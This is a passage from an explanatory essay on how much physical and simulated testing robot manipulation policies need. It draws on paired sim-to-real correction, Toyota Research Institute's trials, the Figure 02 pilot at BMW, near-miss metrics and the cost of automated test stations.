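Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In the 60 scenes that the physical robot also attempts, the policy succeeds 51 times in simulation (85%) and 42 times on the robot (70%). The robot's success rate is 15 percentage points lower on those scenes, so its estimated success rate overall is 80 − 15 = 65%. The physical trials alone would have given 70%. The estimate is lower because the policy's above-average success in simulation on those 60 scenes suggests that they happened to be easier than average.

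With enough simulated trials, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from how much the paired differences vary. If physical scores have standard deviation σ_y, simulated scores have σ_f and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the differences is

$$\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f$$

Simulation helps only if the variance of the difference between physical and simulated scores is smaller than σ_y², the variance of the physical scores alone. When the physical and simulated scores vary equally, ρ, the correlation between them, has to exceed 0.5. A constant bias in the simulator doesn't matter, because the correction removes it, but simulated scores do have to tend to be lower in the scenes where the physical robot scores lower.

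Badithela and colleagues tested this with a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, which they modeled in 3D from single photographs. They tested how well one policy, trained to put a tomato on a plate, did the same with other objects. They gave credit for partial success and averaged each object's scores over five starting positions. For this policy, the correlation between paired physical and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. They estimated that simulation reduced the number of physical trials needed for that precision by over 25%.

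They also tested a version of π0 that they had fine-tuned to put seven objects in a box. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the physical trials. Without the most difficult position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. The simulated results apparently reflected the difficulty of that position, but not which objects would cause trouble from the three easier ones. A developer can't know in advance which case applies, so it is sensible to run a few dozen paired trials before running thousands of simulated ones.

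More simulation can't make up for too few physical trials. In one check, Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulated trials, but the interval stopped shrinking at about 5,000. This limit is severe for rare failures. Sixty physical trials will probably include no dropped bottle, so they can't correct the simulated drop rate. Even if the 25% saving applied to the 30,000 trials in the earlier example, the test would still need 22,500.

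### Toyota Research Institute's physical tests

Most robotics papers report a few dozen physical trials per policy. In 2025, the LBM Team at Toyota Research Institute (TRI) reported 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. An LBM, or large behaviour model, is a policy trained on many tasks. The team tested whether such training helps a two-armed robot learn a particular task, such as setting a breakfast table or coring and slicing an apple.

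Each policy had 50 physical trials per task and condition. The policies ran in random order, and the people running the trials didn't know which one was in control. To recreate each starting scene, they moved the objects until the camera's view matched a stored image. They then answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot grasped the apple and whether the robot dropped it.

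Overall, policies that had first trained on many tasks did better than those trained on one task alone. But even 50 trials per policy often weren't enough to show a difference between them on a single task. Success rates differed significantly on only two of the five complex physical tasks. When the team gave credit for each completed step, the difference was significant on four.

The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Its own scoring also had errors. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original judgement of success in 2.3% of cases. That is tolerable when success rates are around 50%, which was the team's target. But a limit of one failure in 10,000 would allow only three failures in 30,000 trials, and the same rate of disagreement would produce about 700 disputed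 results. A test for rare failures therefore needs to define failure by events that leave little room for judgement, such as a force reading above a set threshold or a broken glass.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a later TRI study, covers 89 policies, with 2,835 physical trials and 58,000 simulated ones, to find out which training data helps. An acceptance test that ran that many physical trials on a single policy without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 950.

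### What factories measure

The test would also have to measure *cycle time*, how long each job takes, because an arm that finishes too late can hold up the whole line. The time limit can change the success rate. In TRI's tests, policies turned a mug upright more often on the physical robot than in simulation. When the team applied the simulator's shorter time limit to the physical trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

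Factories also count *interventions*, usually per shift. An intervention is any time a person has to correct or restart the robot. Several dropped parts may cause as many interventions as one jammed gripper, so the test also needs a separate record of damage. *Mean time between failures* is the number of working hours divided by the number of failures. If a robot fails five times in 1,250 hours, the mean is 250 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 110 to 770 hours.

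A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm, such as a gripper stopping just short of someone's hand. Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, notes in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that benchmarks such as LIBERO rarely focus on near misses or the time between interventions. He also proposes measuring how long a robot takes to recover from faults and how much maintenance it needs. Ando gives no test results for this proposal, but a site manager could record these measures from the first day.

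Near misses are useful because they happen more often than injuries. Suppose a robot has 20 near misses and no injuries in 1,000 hours. Its injury rate is probably below 3 per 1,000 hours, and its near-miss rate is probably between about 12 and 31. That range is narrow enough to detect a software update that triples the near-miss rate. But the near-miss rate can't be converted directly into an injury rate, because nobody knows how many near misses occur for each injury with a new kind of robot.

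In the best-known recent deployment, Assembly Magazine (2025) reports, two Figure 02 humanoids completed an 11-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, and a conventional robot arm did the welding. Figure AI, which makes the humanoids, claims in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that they worked 10-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours.

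That total equals only 125 ten-hour shifts, so the robots can't have worked full shifts for all 11 months. This fits Figure AI's account that testing came before full deployment. It is still far more work than a demonstration video could show.

According to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, Figure AI's goals were a welding cycle of at most 84 seconds (including 37 for loading), more than 99% of parts placed correctly per shift, and no interventions. The article also mentions a few hardware failures. The goals are not results, and the accuracy goal is modest by safety standards, because at roughly 72 parts an hour a robot could misplace seven parts in every 10-hour shift and still meet it. Whether that matters depends on whether a misplaced part stops the line or injures someone.

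Figure AI's list of highlights doesn't include counts of dropped parts, near misses, or the hours people spent within the robots' reach. The 1,250 hours are good evidence that the robots can do useful work, but without those counts they are weak evidence about risk. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the 3/n rule would exclude only injury rates above about one per 420 hours.

BMW Group has since announced it is preparing to use the newer Figure 03 at Spartanburg to put parts in order for the assembly line. Both the robot and the task are new, so the earlier record can help in planning the next test but can't replace it.

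Physical separation similarly limits what a deployment can show. Agility's humanoids, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Thousands of hours there could show that they rarely drop or damage parts, but would show little about how they behave when someone walks into their path, because the cage keeps people out.

### From simulation to wider use

No single test can supply all the evidence, so a sensible procedure moves from simulation to a fenced trial, then to supervised work and finally to wider use. Before each stage, the buyer and developer should agree on which events count as failures, how many are acceptable and what would return the robot to an earlier stage. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain failures away.

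*Simulation* comes first because failures there do no physical harm. Developers can compare many versions of a policy, move the objects and cameras, and reject any version that often hits things. The EgoGym team, Cui and colleagues, did much of this before using a robot. They then ran 250 physical trials of picking up objects, with ten attempts at each of 25 unfamiliar objects in five unfamiliar scenes. They also sent their policy to three outside institutions for testing, but all three had people among the paper's authors, so the tests weren't fully independent. Simulation can't establish the physical failure rate or reveal a hazard that nobody modeled.

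A *fenced trial* puts the physical robot to work with nobody in reach. It adds real motors, cameras and contact forces, and it lets engineers cause problems deliberately and measure the results, for example by wetting the bottles, knocking the camera mount or shining a lamp into the lens. They should also test the safeguards by pushing a dummy into the arm's path, at working speed and in poor light. A few thousand trials can show that the common kinds of failure seldom happen. But they don't show how the robot behaves around people, who may reach for the same bottle as the robot.

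The trial should record first attempts separately from retries. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the robot picked up the object on the first try in 83% of trials, and in 90% with up to ten retries. Most of the remaining failures happened because the model that checked the result misclassified a failed attempt as a success. After such an error, the robot could continue its task while a bottle lies on the floor.

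In *supervised work*, the robot does its real job with its safeguards active and a trained person ready to stop it. This stage adds the actual mix of bottles, lighting and passers-by, including combinations the engineers didn't think of. If the supervisor stops the arm just before it hits a carton, the engineers should record a probable collision, because otherwise an attentive supervisor makes the policy look better than it is. The supervisor's presence also changes how other people behave near the robot, and even a month of work is too short to reveal very rare injuries.

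*Wider use* adds hours and variety. Showing that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours, the level that safety standards commonly require of an industrial robot's safety functions, takes about 3 million hours without such a failure. A hundred robots working 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years, and a thousand would need 18 months. The robots will therefore be in service long before anyone can confirm the rate directly. Their owners should expand use gradually, report near misses across all sites and be able to stop the whole fleet if a new kind of failure appears. Hours at one site are weaker evidence about another if people there come closer to the robot or it handles different goods.

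### The cost of physical trials

Robot makers could object that nobody can afford this much testing. The OpenVLA comparison ran about 25 trials per hour of labour, and at that pace 30,000 trials would take 1,200 hours. After its physical tests, TRI's team discovered that a coding error had affected the training of its large models. It checked the effect in simulation because repeating the physical tests would have cost too much. A small robot maker can hardly be expected to run tens of thousands of trials for every product if a large research institute can't afford to repeat its own tests.

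Automation reduces the labour considerably. AutoEval, a test station built by Zhou and colleagues, runs about 500 trials in 24 hours, and a person has to step in about three times during that period. Setting it up for a new task takes one to three hours of work.

| Clean trials | Failure rate ruled out | Staff time at 25 trials an hour | Time on one automated station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 12 hours | 14 hours |
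| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 120 hours | 6 days |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 1,200 hours | 60 days |

An automated station can't repair a broken glass, so it would have to use unbreakable substitutes and record each drop. Its motors also wear and overheat. But a company that plans to sell thousands of robots can afford 60 days of testing on one station, or six days on ten.

The amount of testing needed can also depend on how much harm a failure could do. An arm that can only drop plastic bottles inside a fence may need a few hundred trials, because its owner can tolerate an occasional drop, but an arm that carries glass above a walkway needs far more.

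For serious harm, testing the policy and the safeguard separately saves the most trials. Suppose the policy makes no dangerous movements in 3,000 trials, and the safeguard stops every such movement in another 3,000. Each result gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the two fail independently, we can be at least 90% confident that dangerous contact happens less than once in a million tasks. Testing the whole system directly would take about 3 million tasks instead of 6,000 trials. But the failures may not be independent, because glare or a power fault might affect both the policy and the safeguard. Some of the trials therefore need to test the two together under those conditions.

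Ordinary work can supply many of the remaining trials at little extra cost. A robot that handles a thousand bottles a day under supervision completes 30,000 trials in 30 days. The BMW robots loaded 90,000 parts. If someone had monitored every load and found no drops, that would have ruled out drop rates above one in 30,000.

This reply to the cost objection is strongest for a robot that does one job with a stable policy, and weaker for a home robot that does hundreds of jobs or a policy that changes every month. Ando recommends regression tests after each update, which means repeating earlier tests to check that nothing has become worse. Repeating the full 30,000 trials for a single task after every monthly update would keep two automated stations busy all year. A developer could instead rerun all the situations in which previous versions failed, along with a smaller random sample, and keep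 the existing evidence for safeguards that the update didn't change.
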